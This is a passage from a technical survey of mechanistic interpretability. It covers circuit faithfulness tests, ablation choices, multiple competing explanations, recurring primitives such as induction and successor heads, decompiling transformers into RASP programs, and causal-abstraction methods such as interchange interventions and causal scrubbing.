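The failures on equivalence are less damaging than they look, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored very slightly lower on every example would fail. The passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one. The two trained circuits that passed any test came from small toy transformers.

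The name and year circuits look better when compared with random circuits. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so the original researchers had clearly found something real. But they had also included too many edges, since Shi and colleagues could delete about half of those in the year circuit and about 20% of those in the name circuit without making either less faithful. Some of the edges that ACDC "missed" on year comparison may therefore have been unnecessary.

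Knockout results can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted sentence, knocking out the name or year circuit did more harm than knocking out the entire model. Replacing only the circuit's activations leaves the rest of the model working on the original sentence, and this conflict, which doesn't arise when the whole model runs on the corrupted sentence, probably causes the extra damage. The anomaly disappeared when they used zero ablation instead.

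### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Faithfulness scores are just as sensitive to how researchers do the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices they have to make. These are how large the units should be, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, which token positions to ablate, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Among seven published studies, no two made the same six choices.

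Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described the name circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads outside the circuit. That test leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads intact, including those missing from the description. Ablating the unlisted connections as well is a stricter test. Miller and colleagues found that reasonable-looking changes of this kind to the test often altered the score significantly, for this circuit and two others.

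They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Under Wang and colleagues' mean ablation, for example, the circuit only had to choose between two names. Under zero ablation, it would also have to make the model produce a name. The 87% figure for the name circuit therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation used to test it.

How a circuit is evaluated can make a very large difference to the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the evaluation kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge than when it kept only the edges ACDC had selected. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the results of zero ablation and resample ablation disagreed completely for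 the same neurons.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

A circuit could pass all these tests and still reveal little about its task if the same parts matter for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this possibility in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, the name task and school science questions. They used two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients or similar signals to estimate the effect of patching each part without actually patching it. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top-ranked 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

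| Measure | Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| | Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | Heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| | Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. The neuron circuits were task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model and got results similar to those for neurons.

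Shared MLPs explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task. Addition was the main exception. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

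These results apply less directly to circuits found by hand. Wang and colleagues chose 26 heads through targeted experiments and described what each class does, whereas Li and Subramani sometimes ablated whole MLPs by the dozen, which would probably damage almost any task. Li and Subramani's study does undermine the common inference that tasks with overlapping circuits share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues, for instance, drew this inference after finding that the name task and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. If unrelated tasks also share most of their important parts, the inference needs more evidence than the overlap.

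### Several explanations for one behaviour

Better experiments may not lead to a single explanation of a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

Several explanations can fit the same network, as an example with invented weights shows. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. It has three hidden neurons, p = a + b, q = max(a + b − 1, 0) and r = max(1 − a − b, 0). Its output is 0.75 + 0.25p − 1.25q − 0.75r, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

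| Inputs equal to 1 | p | q | r | Output | Output without p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The full network and the circuit made of q and r alone both give the right answers. Within the full network, an analyst can also label p as an OR gate by setting the threshold between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate by setting it between 1 and 2. Either label is consistent with the other neurons and the output.

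Méloux and colleagues found the same two kinds of ambiguity on a much larger scale. In one trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently labelled as logic gates in 536 ways. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and swapped activations between inputs to find neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second.

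Some of that total comes from requiring every neuron to be interpreted as a logic gate. In the invented network, the single description "p counts the inputs that are 1" covers both rival labels. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss this way because they differ in which neurons and connections they include.

Language models might have fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks, since they have to perform many tasks with the same parts. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations in networks trained on several logic gates at once, though the decline levelled off after four gates. But there is also reason to expect the problem to persist, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. There are so many possible circuits (roughly 10²¹⁰ sets of 68 edges in GPT-2 Small) that some very different ones must add up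 to almost the same output. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, the small remaining difference doesn't change the prediction. The proof doesn't show that each of these circuits corresponds to a recognisable mechanism.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* offers some direct evidence from pre-trained language models by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative explanations are common when the model is uncertain about a question and less common when it answers confidently.

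Méloux and colleagues discuss several ways to respond when more than one explanation fits a network. One is to prefer the simplest, but this didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. Stricter criteria could require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Researchers could also accept several explanations, provided that each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That would suit researchers who claim only that an abstraction predicts the effects of certain interventions, but it would be little help to those who claim that it identifies the algorithm.

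### Stable algorithms with changing parts

A more optimistic reply is that different circuits are often different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model sees a sequence of random words, then other words, then the start of the first sequence, which it has to continue. They extracted 75 circuits, with three runs for each model on each set of words (four frequency bands and a mixed control).

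The circuits varied a great deal. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), even two runs on words from the same frequency band had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.39, and circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less. But edges found in only one band also helped in the other conditions, so the lower overlap between bands may not mean that the model processes rare and common words differently. Adding these edges to those common to all conditions produced an average improvement on the other conditions that was 81–97% as large as on the band they came from, depending on the model. Edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Most importantly for the published account, 85–100% of the route from previous-token heads to induction heads was present in every condition.

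To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The tests did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so they could have missed some specialisation there.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe a study by Tigges and colleagues that followed the name circuit and a circuit for predicting the next item in a series through 300 billion tokens of training and across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed much the same even when individual components changed. This is probably the best evidence that the published accounts describe something more durable than a list of heads in one model. But it depends on correct labels for the heads' roles, and the doubtful label for head 2.6 comes from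 the same study.

Other tasks seem to involve more than one mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that a faithfulness score would not reveal this. It ran a standard search on an equal mixture of addition problems and box-tracking questions in Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the fully ablated one, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box-tracking, at least as well as circuits found for each task separately. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on box-tracking, and the one found for box-tracking alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the search on the mixture had combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

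They then compared variants of the same task, such as name sentences with two or three people, in three models. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

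Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which edges matter for them before searching for circuits. In the seven clearest pairs, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not reliably more distinct than circuits from random groups.

All nine pairs for induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, transferred in both directions, but only 3 of 21 pairs for the name task did. The induction result fits the stability that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. Of the trained circuits, induction also came closest to meeting Shi and colleagues' standards. It is therefore a safer reference than the better-known name circuit, at least for what the parts do together.

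## Drawing candidate primitives from known circuits

Induction held up better under rechecking than the other trained circuits. Its two steps, copying the previous token and then matching on it, are natural candidates for a list of basic operations. Other circuits suggest three more: inhibiting a candidate answer, stepping to the next item in a series, and looking something up through a pointer. An operation belongs on the list if it shortens the description of a circuit, turns up in circuits besides those that suggested it, and predicts behaviour that researchers had not observed when they named it. Prediction matters most, because a vague label can easily meet the other two conditions.

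### Inhibition in a second task

In the name circuit, S-inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same steps in a task without names. The prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The researchers first reproduced the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium, the model they used for both tasks. For each task, they kept the 2% of heads that mattered most. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were the three inhibition heads and a negative mover, used only in the name task, and three heads that carry the object in question to the final position, used only in the colour task.

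Given Li and Subramani's results, overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, but Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the model. Without the intervention, the model named the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

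The rise is not very surprising, since the researchers had told the heads which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and forcing that head alone already gave 78.1%. The inhibition heads' effect on later parts of the model is better evidence. On examples the model had already answered correctly, the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer's logit. Both changes are expected from the name circuit, so inhibition meets the third condition in at least one new task.

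The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model, whereas Merullo and colleagues describe the negative movers in GPT-2 Small as attending to all the names. This is another reason to describe what a head reads separately from what it writes.

Other tasks share much less. The published accounts of the year-comparison circuit and the name circuit share two induction heads, so Merullo and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they say the circuits have essentially no overlap.

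### Stepping to the next item

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) defined these heads from the weights. They passed each token's embedding through the first MLP, then through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the next item in the series received the highest logit of any item in that series. A head qualifies if this held for more than half of the tokens they tested, which included numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

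In Pythia-1.4B, the head relies partly on features that represent an item's position in its series, modulo 10. One such feature is active for "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained only on numerals predicted the right value for 94 of 102 other tokens, so different series share part of their representation.

Gould and colleagues then made the head favour "eighth" by replacing the feature for 5 with the feature for 7 in the representation of "fifth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The edits worked much less well when the new digit was lower, because the head generally favours later items, a bias that the modulo-10 features do not capture. They did not work for days or letters.

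"Increment" is therefore a useful primitive, but it doesn't fully describe even this one head. On ordinary text, stepping to the next item accounted for only about 38% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completes acronyms. For example, it favours "OSD" after attending to "Defense". A vocabulary should use "increment" to describe what the head does with items in a series, not the head as a whole.

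### Looking up through a pointer

The position signal in the name circuit works as a pointer, because it directs later heads to a position without identifying the word there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes a more elaborate case in much larger models. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must answer what one of them believes a container holds. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup holds.

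The proposed mechanism, a "lookback", depends on labels that mark each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. The model stores the labels for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee", where they act as an address. It stores the payload, the label "second drink", next to them. Copies of the labels for Carla and the cup act as a pointer at the end of the question. An attention head finds the address that matches the pointer and fetches the payload. A further lookback then uses the "second drink" label to fetch the word "coffee".

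Prakash and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 80 pairs of stories. The other story in each pair reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so its right answer might be "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the residual stream at the final token from that story into the original one, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither question. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea". The middle layers must carry the drink's place in the order, which the model converts into a word a few layers later.

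The evidence is weaker for a third lookback, which the model seems to use when one character can see what the other does. With only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what this lookback fetches, and order may look more important than it is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how lookup by position fails as a text introduces more groups of related items, and proposes two further mechanisms. One finds the group that contains the word in the question, and the other uses a pointer from the answer word back to itself.

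Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, 2025) found another pointer in a small network trained to translate symbols into colours and rearrange them. To output a colour, an attention head selects the colour whose symbol is in the right position in the question, such as third. Ablating the heads that pass this position along removed the position from the information that the output head matches on.

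Prakash and colleagues regard lookback as fundamentally different from induction, because the model copies the same label both to the place that holds the information and to the place that needs it. In induction, only the earlier place receives a copy, and the current token serves as the query. But the lookup itself has the same form in each case:

| Circuit | What must match | What the head fetches |
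|---|---|---|
| Induction | Current token and the token before the earlier position | The token at the earlier position |
| Lookback for the drink's label | Character and object in the question and those stored at the drink | The drink's place in the story |
| Lookback for the answer | The drink's place in the story | The drink |
| Symbols and colours | A symbol's place in the question | The colour |

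One primitive, "find the position with a matching label and fetch what is stored there", covers all four rows if the description also specifies the label and the content. The steps that put the labels in place would remain separate. This shortens the description and keeps the difference that Prakash and colleagues point out visible.

### Shared operations in different circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested whether a circuit for one string-edit operation contains a circuit for another. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations, such as copying, repeating or reversing a string, and searched for a set of neuron-level activations that was enough to perform each one. They then tried each circuit on the other operations.

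The circuit for repeating a string twice copied a string correctly 90% of the time, but the circuit for copying never repeated one correctly. The circuit for swapping the first and last symbols copied correctly 65% of the time, and the circuit for reversing a string never copied correctly. This suggests that repeating and swapping use the copying machinery and add something to it, such as a way to start again at the end of the string. The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because Mondorf and colleagues fixed everything outside the copying circuit at its average value during copying, which may itself have made the network stop after one copy.

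*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against recurrence. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns in three models with about a billion active parameters each and ablated them on four tasks. No two of the twelve task-model combinations depended mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree. On the name task, ablating previous-token heads did the most damage in Pythia (accuracy fell by 82 percentage points), while the most damaging ablations were of S-inhibition heads in OLMo (32 points) and name movers in OLMoE (18 points). Ablating the name movers in Pythia raised accuracy by 7 points.

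These figures are limited because an attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes, and because the effect of ablating random heads varied a lot. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name in only 57% of sentences, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the two set-ups must differ importantly. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that the name circuit in GPT-2 Small is the standard way to do the task.

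Differences between models' circuits are less of a problem for a vocabulary of primitives, since models can combine the same operations in different ways. All three models have heads with each familiar pattern, and OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads in three of its four tasks. Individual operations seem to recur more than complete circuits do. Researchers still have to check each new case, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence.

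### Circuits as programs

A list of operations becomes a language once it has rules for combining them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced one such language, RASP, in 2021. Its variables hold one value for each position in the text, and it has three main kinds of operation:

- **Select** compares a value at each position (the query) with values at other positions (the keys) and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition.
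- **Aggregate** averages another variable over the positions that select has marked.
- **Elementwise operations** compute a new value at each position from the values already there.

Select corresponds to the part of an attention head that determines where it reads, aggregate to the part that moves information, and elementwise operations to the MLP. Induction takes two lines:

```
previous = aggregate(select(key=position, query=position, "key == query - 1"), token)
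next     = aggregate(select(key=previous, query=token, "key == query"), token)
```

For the text A B C A, the first line stores A at B, B at C, and C at the final A. The second line searches from the final A for a position where `previous` is A, finds position 2, and returns B. The other version of induction, which passes along a position instead of a token, would be a different program, so RASP can distinguish the two.

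Researchers can compile RASP programs into transformers, but that doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead extracted programs from trained networks.

### Decompiling a trained transformer

They use a variant called D-RASP, whose select operation gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no:

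score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Here q(i) is the query variable at position i, k(s) is the key variable at position s, and A is a matrix that belongs to the program. Aggregate applies a softmax to the scores, as real attention does. A final operation, project, converts variables into logits.

The method begins by rewriting the whole network as a program. At the start, the residual stream is Et + Pp, where t marks the token at a position, p marks the position itself, and E and P are the embedding matrices. The score in a first-layer head is therefore

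(Et_i + Pp_i)ᵀ W_QK (Et_s + Pp_s)

This multiplies out into four select operations, which compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. For the token-to-token comparison, A is EᵀW_QK E, a table with a row for each query token and a column for each key token. This table is much easier to read than a matrix that acts on the residual stream. The method treats later layers the same way and gives each path through the attention heads its own variable.

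Layer normalisation complicates this because it divides the stream by a number that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact if a constant can replace that number without changing the result. In practice, they train the constants and check that the predictions stay nearly the same.

The exact program is far too long to read. A model with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string, becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method therefore prunes the program, using adjustable gates to replace what each connection carries with a learned constant. Training rewards removing connections as long as the predictions stay close to the original ones. To avoid writing out every line, the method prunes whole components before individual paths. The pruned program for this model has three lines, which average the tokens in the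 string and use the average directly as the logits, so the most frequent symbol gets the highest logit.

Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining matrix with a simple one from a library. For example, the entry "key equals query" has large values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and "key equals query minus one" has them one step off the diagonal. It tries the entries in a fixed order and keeps the first one that preserves at least 95% of the pruned program's accuracy. If none does, it pushes the numbers in the matrix towards zero and whole numbers to make the matrix easier to read. MLPs have a separate library, which includes an operation that keeps only the largest value.

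### Which models yield a program

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the model at every position where the model was trained to give an answer. They trained small models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested both models and programs on strings of up to 150.

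For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting between two numbers and several kinds of copying, at least one model still worked on the longer strings. The method extracted a program from a model for each of these eight tasks. No model handled longer strings for binary addition, parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s) or copying strings with repeated symbols, and decompilation failed on all three. The researchers also trained models to predict which symbols could come next under 17 sets of formal rules. Fourteen of these models worked on longer strings. The method extracted programs from nine of the fourteen and from none of the other three.

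Huang and colleagues take the failures as evidence about the models, since a model that has learned a general procedure should have a short program and one that relies on shortcuts should not. A model that yielded no program might instead follow a simple one on short strings but behave erratically on long ones, which no short program could match. They tested this on six models that were nearly perfect only on short strings. When a program had to match the model only on short strings, three of the models yielded one and three still did not.

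Whether a model generalises also does not fully predict whether it can be decompiled into a program. The researchers trained ten copies of a small model, from different random starting points, to do majority voting on several interleaved strings. None reached 90% accuracy on the longest strings, yet two yielded programs. All ten models trained to copy strings with no repeated pairs reached that accuracy, but only seven yielded programs. Models trained on the same task often yielded similar programs, and all ten trained to find the most frequent symbol yielded the same one.

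Each of these models learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think parts of a language model might have short programs, but they do not expect a whole model to have one.

### Does the library return only what went into it?

The program for copying a string without repeats is essentially the two-line induction program above. But the library already contained "key equals query minus one" and "key equals query", and other researchers had proposed that transformers copy this way. The extraction could therefore be circular too.

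Parts of the library look tailored to the tasks. One entry for MLPs applies only to strings of 0s and 1s, and the researchers suggest adding new entries after inspecting an MLP by hand. The acceptance rule also favours simple descriptions. If leaving an MLP's input unchanged gives a match of at least 92%, the method chooses that description without trying the others. And because the test compares predictions but not probabilities, a program with sharper attention than the model can still pass.

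Even so, the library had less influence than the objection implies. It supplied only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. Replacing learned operations with library entries left the average match with the original models unchanged at 95%. When the researchers rounded the matrices of a copying model without the library, the same diagonal and off-diagonal patterns appeared, though less clearly.

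The counting model's output matrix maps each number to the next one, much as a successor head does. The library had no such entry for output matrices, so the method left the matrix as the network had learned it, and the researchers recognised the operation by inspecting it. "Increment" has therefore been found both in pre-trained language models and in a small network trained only to count, although neither was given it as a primitive.

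The objection also applies, at a deeper level, to select, aggregate and the elementwise operations themselves. Any GPT-2-style transformer that meets the condition on layer normalisation has a D-RASP program, so having one is not evidence that the model uses these operations in a meaningful way. The evidence is how short the program is after pruning, and the failures on parity and addition show that pruning doesn't always produce a short program.

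Prediction is the least tested of the three conditions here. The programs match the models on strings three times as long as those used in training, but the pruning step also used strings that long. New kinds of input would be a harder test. For example, if a string contained the same symbol twice, the program for copying without repeats would give equal weight to the two symbols that followed it. An experimenter could check whether the trained model does the same.

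## Testing an abstraction by swapping internal states

A program can give the same output as a network on every input and still compute it by different steps. Swapping internal values can reveal the difference. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind such tests.

### The same swap in an algorithm and a network

The experimenter first writes the proposed algorithm as a causal graph, in which each variable depends on the variables that point to it. A neural network is also a causal graph, with a variable for every activation. The experimenter then assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own part of the network and ignores the activations left over. Many activation patterns can stand for the same value, so a range of patterns over four neurons might all count as "true".

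An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The experimenter runs the algorithm on the source, notes the value of a variable V, and then runs the algorithm on the base with V set to that value. In the network, the experimenter does the same with Π, the part that stands for V. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, Π ← Π(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s))

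N is the network's output and A is the algorithm's. An accuracy of 1 means every tested swap had the same effect on both outputs.

In the name task, the variable could be the position of the repeated name. A two-step algorithm sets P to "first" or "second", depending on which of the two opening names occurs again, and then outputs the name in the other place. Suppose the base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". P is "second", and the answer is "Mary". The algorithm makes these predictions for three sources:

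| Source | P in the source | Source's own answer | Answer for the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Paul … Paul | second | Anna | Mary |
| John and Mary … John | first | Mary | John |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | first | Anna | John |

The source "Anna and Paul … Paul" gives a weak test because a swap that had no effect would pass it. "John and Mary … John" is a much better source because its correct answer is "Mary", the same as the base's. A network that outputs "John" after the swap therefore can't be repeating the answer to either sentence.

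In GPT-2 Small, the natural place to look for P is the residual stream at the final "to" after layer 8, because the S-inhibition heads have written to it by then and the name movers have not yet read it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, reports swaps between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. Swapping the whole stream at that point made the model prefer the repeated name in 54.8% of cases. But the stream also carries whatever else the model has computed at that position, so this swap doesn't isolate P.

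### Learning the direction that holds a variable

Distributed alignment search narrows the location down. In the simplest case, the experimenter looks for a single direction v, of length 1, and swaps only the component of the state along it:

h_new = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v

Here h_b and h_s are the states on the base and the source. Training adjusts v so that the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. For a variable that needs more than one dimension, the method learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps the first few coordinates. The experimenter usually chooses how many coordinates to swap, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number.

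Even a perfect score can leave doubt about what the variable is. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments in two experiments. In one, the variable recorded whether two objects were equal, and the researchers could not break it down further. In the other, it recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The network behaved under swaps as if it stored this relation, but the representation consisted of smaller ones that identified the individual words.

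For the name task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that, when swapped, flipped the answer in 74.8% of cases. Swapping this direction worked better than swapping the complete state, perhaps because other information in the state counteracts the swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, got about 70% with the same method and then tested other locations. They got 11% just before layer 8 and 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, so the variable appears mostly where one would expect it from the name circuit.

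For single heads in layer 8, however, the score was 0%, and the two S-inhibition heads there, 8.6 and 8.10, together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads. That may be true, but the accuracy counts only complete flips, so a head that moves the model halfway from "Mary" to "John" scores the same as a head that does nothing. A score of 0% is therefore poor evidence that a head carries none of the signal.

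### Swaps that should change nothing

Chan and colleagues introduced a complementary test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The experimenter states which connections in the network matter and what information each one carries, then replaces the activations throughout. A connection that supposedly doesn't matter gets its value from a random other input, while one that supposedly carries a property P of the input gets its value from another input with the same P. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

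The developers of the method tried it on induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They looked only at tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The score for a hypothesis is the share of that gap which the model recovers:

recovered = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / (0.213 − 0.160)

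In the simple account, an induction head's queries and values come only from the embedding of the token at each position, and its keys come only from the previous-token head. The researchers scrubbed each of the three inputs separately, then all three together.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
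| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead of that, three of those heads reduced to "attends to the current token", for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account recovered only 35%, although two of its three parts looked fairly good when tested alone. Scrubbing one input leaves the others intact, so testing a hypothesis piece by piece can make it look more accurate than it is.

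The additions show that first-layer heads often attend to the current token and write a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads use. The induction heads also seem to match on more than one preceding token, which fits the corrected measurements that Elhage and colleagues published for their own two-layer model. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, as one head did at "Democratic". Because a first-layer head reads only embeddings, this gives the same output as attending to the current token alone. The last hypothesis in the table loses little by treating the two as equivalent.

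The hypothesis that recovered 91% isn't clearly better than the one that recovered 86%, because it lets four heads run as they normally do without specifying what they contribute. A hypothesis that everything matters would recover 100% and explain nothing, so a scrubbing score means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis was.

Geiger and colleagues point out another limit of causal scrubbing. It uses the algorithm only to choose inputs that agree on a variable. It never sets that variable to a new value in the algorithm, so it can't show that the network would respond to a new value as the algorithm does.

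### Comparing the intermediate steps directly

Both kinds of swap judge the network by its output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that an explanation should also match the states in between. They treat the network and the explanation as two chains of steps and connect them with two translations. One, written α, turns an activation into the symbol that the explanation uses at that point. The other, γ, turns a symbol back into an activation. They then require four things at every step i:

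| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run both chains from the start to step i. The network's state, translated by α, must equal the explanation's. |
| Component equivalence | Translate the network's state just before step i and apply only the explanation's step i. The result must equal the network's translated state after step i. |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the explanation to step i, translate its state by γ, and let the network finish. The network's answer must stay the same. |
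| Component replaceability | Replace only the network's step i with the explanation's. The network's answer must stay the same. |

Each condition has to hold on a share of at least 1 − ε of the inputs. With t for the network and h for the explanation, prefix equivalence is

Pr[α_i(t_1…i(x)) = h_1…i(α_0(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

The prefix axioms don't follow from the component axioms with the same ε, because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as half of them. Palumbo and colleagues think that Nanda and colleagues, in their work on modular addition, gave evidence similar to the two component tests but didn't check the prefixes.

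Their new case is a two-block transformer they trained on 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of clauses, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. In this example, making x₁ true satisfies both. The network's first block parses the text into clauses. The second evaluates the formula under the possible assignments, which is feasible because there are only 32 for five variables. Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first block but not the second, so the researchers fitted decision trees to the second block's behaviour. They report that this explanation and the one for modular addition both satisfy the four axioms.

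An activation can contain information that the network never uses, and α might read that information. The replaceability axioms partly guard against this, but the analyst designs both translations, and Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as a minimal set that may not always be sufficient. The tests also compare the network and the explanation on the same input, so they don't cover what happens when a variable takes its value from a different input.

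### Directions that are normally silent

Makelov and colleagues object that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal passes through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, though a nonzero value would change the output.

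Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and an experimenter swaps along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The swap picks up the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and changes the output through h₂, which is normally dormant.

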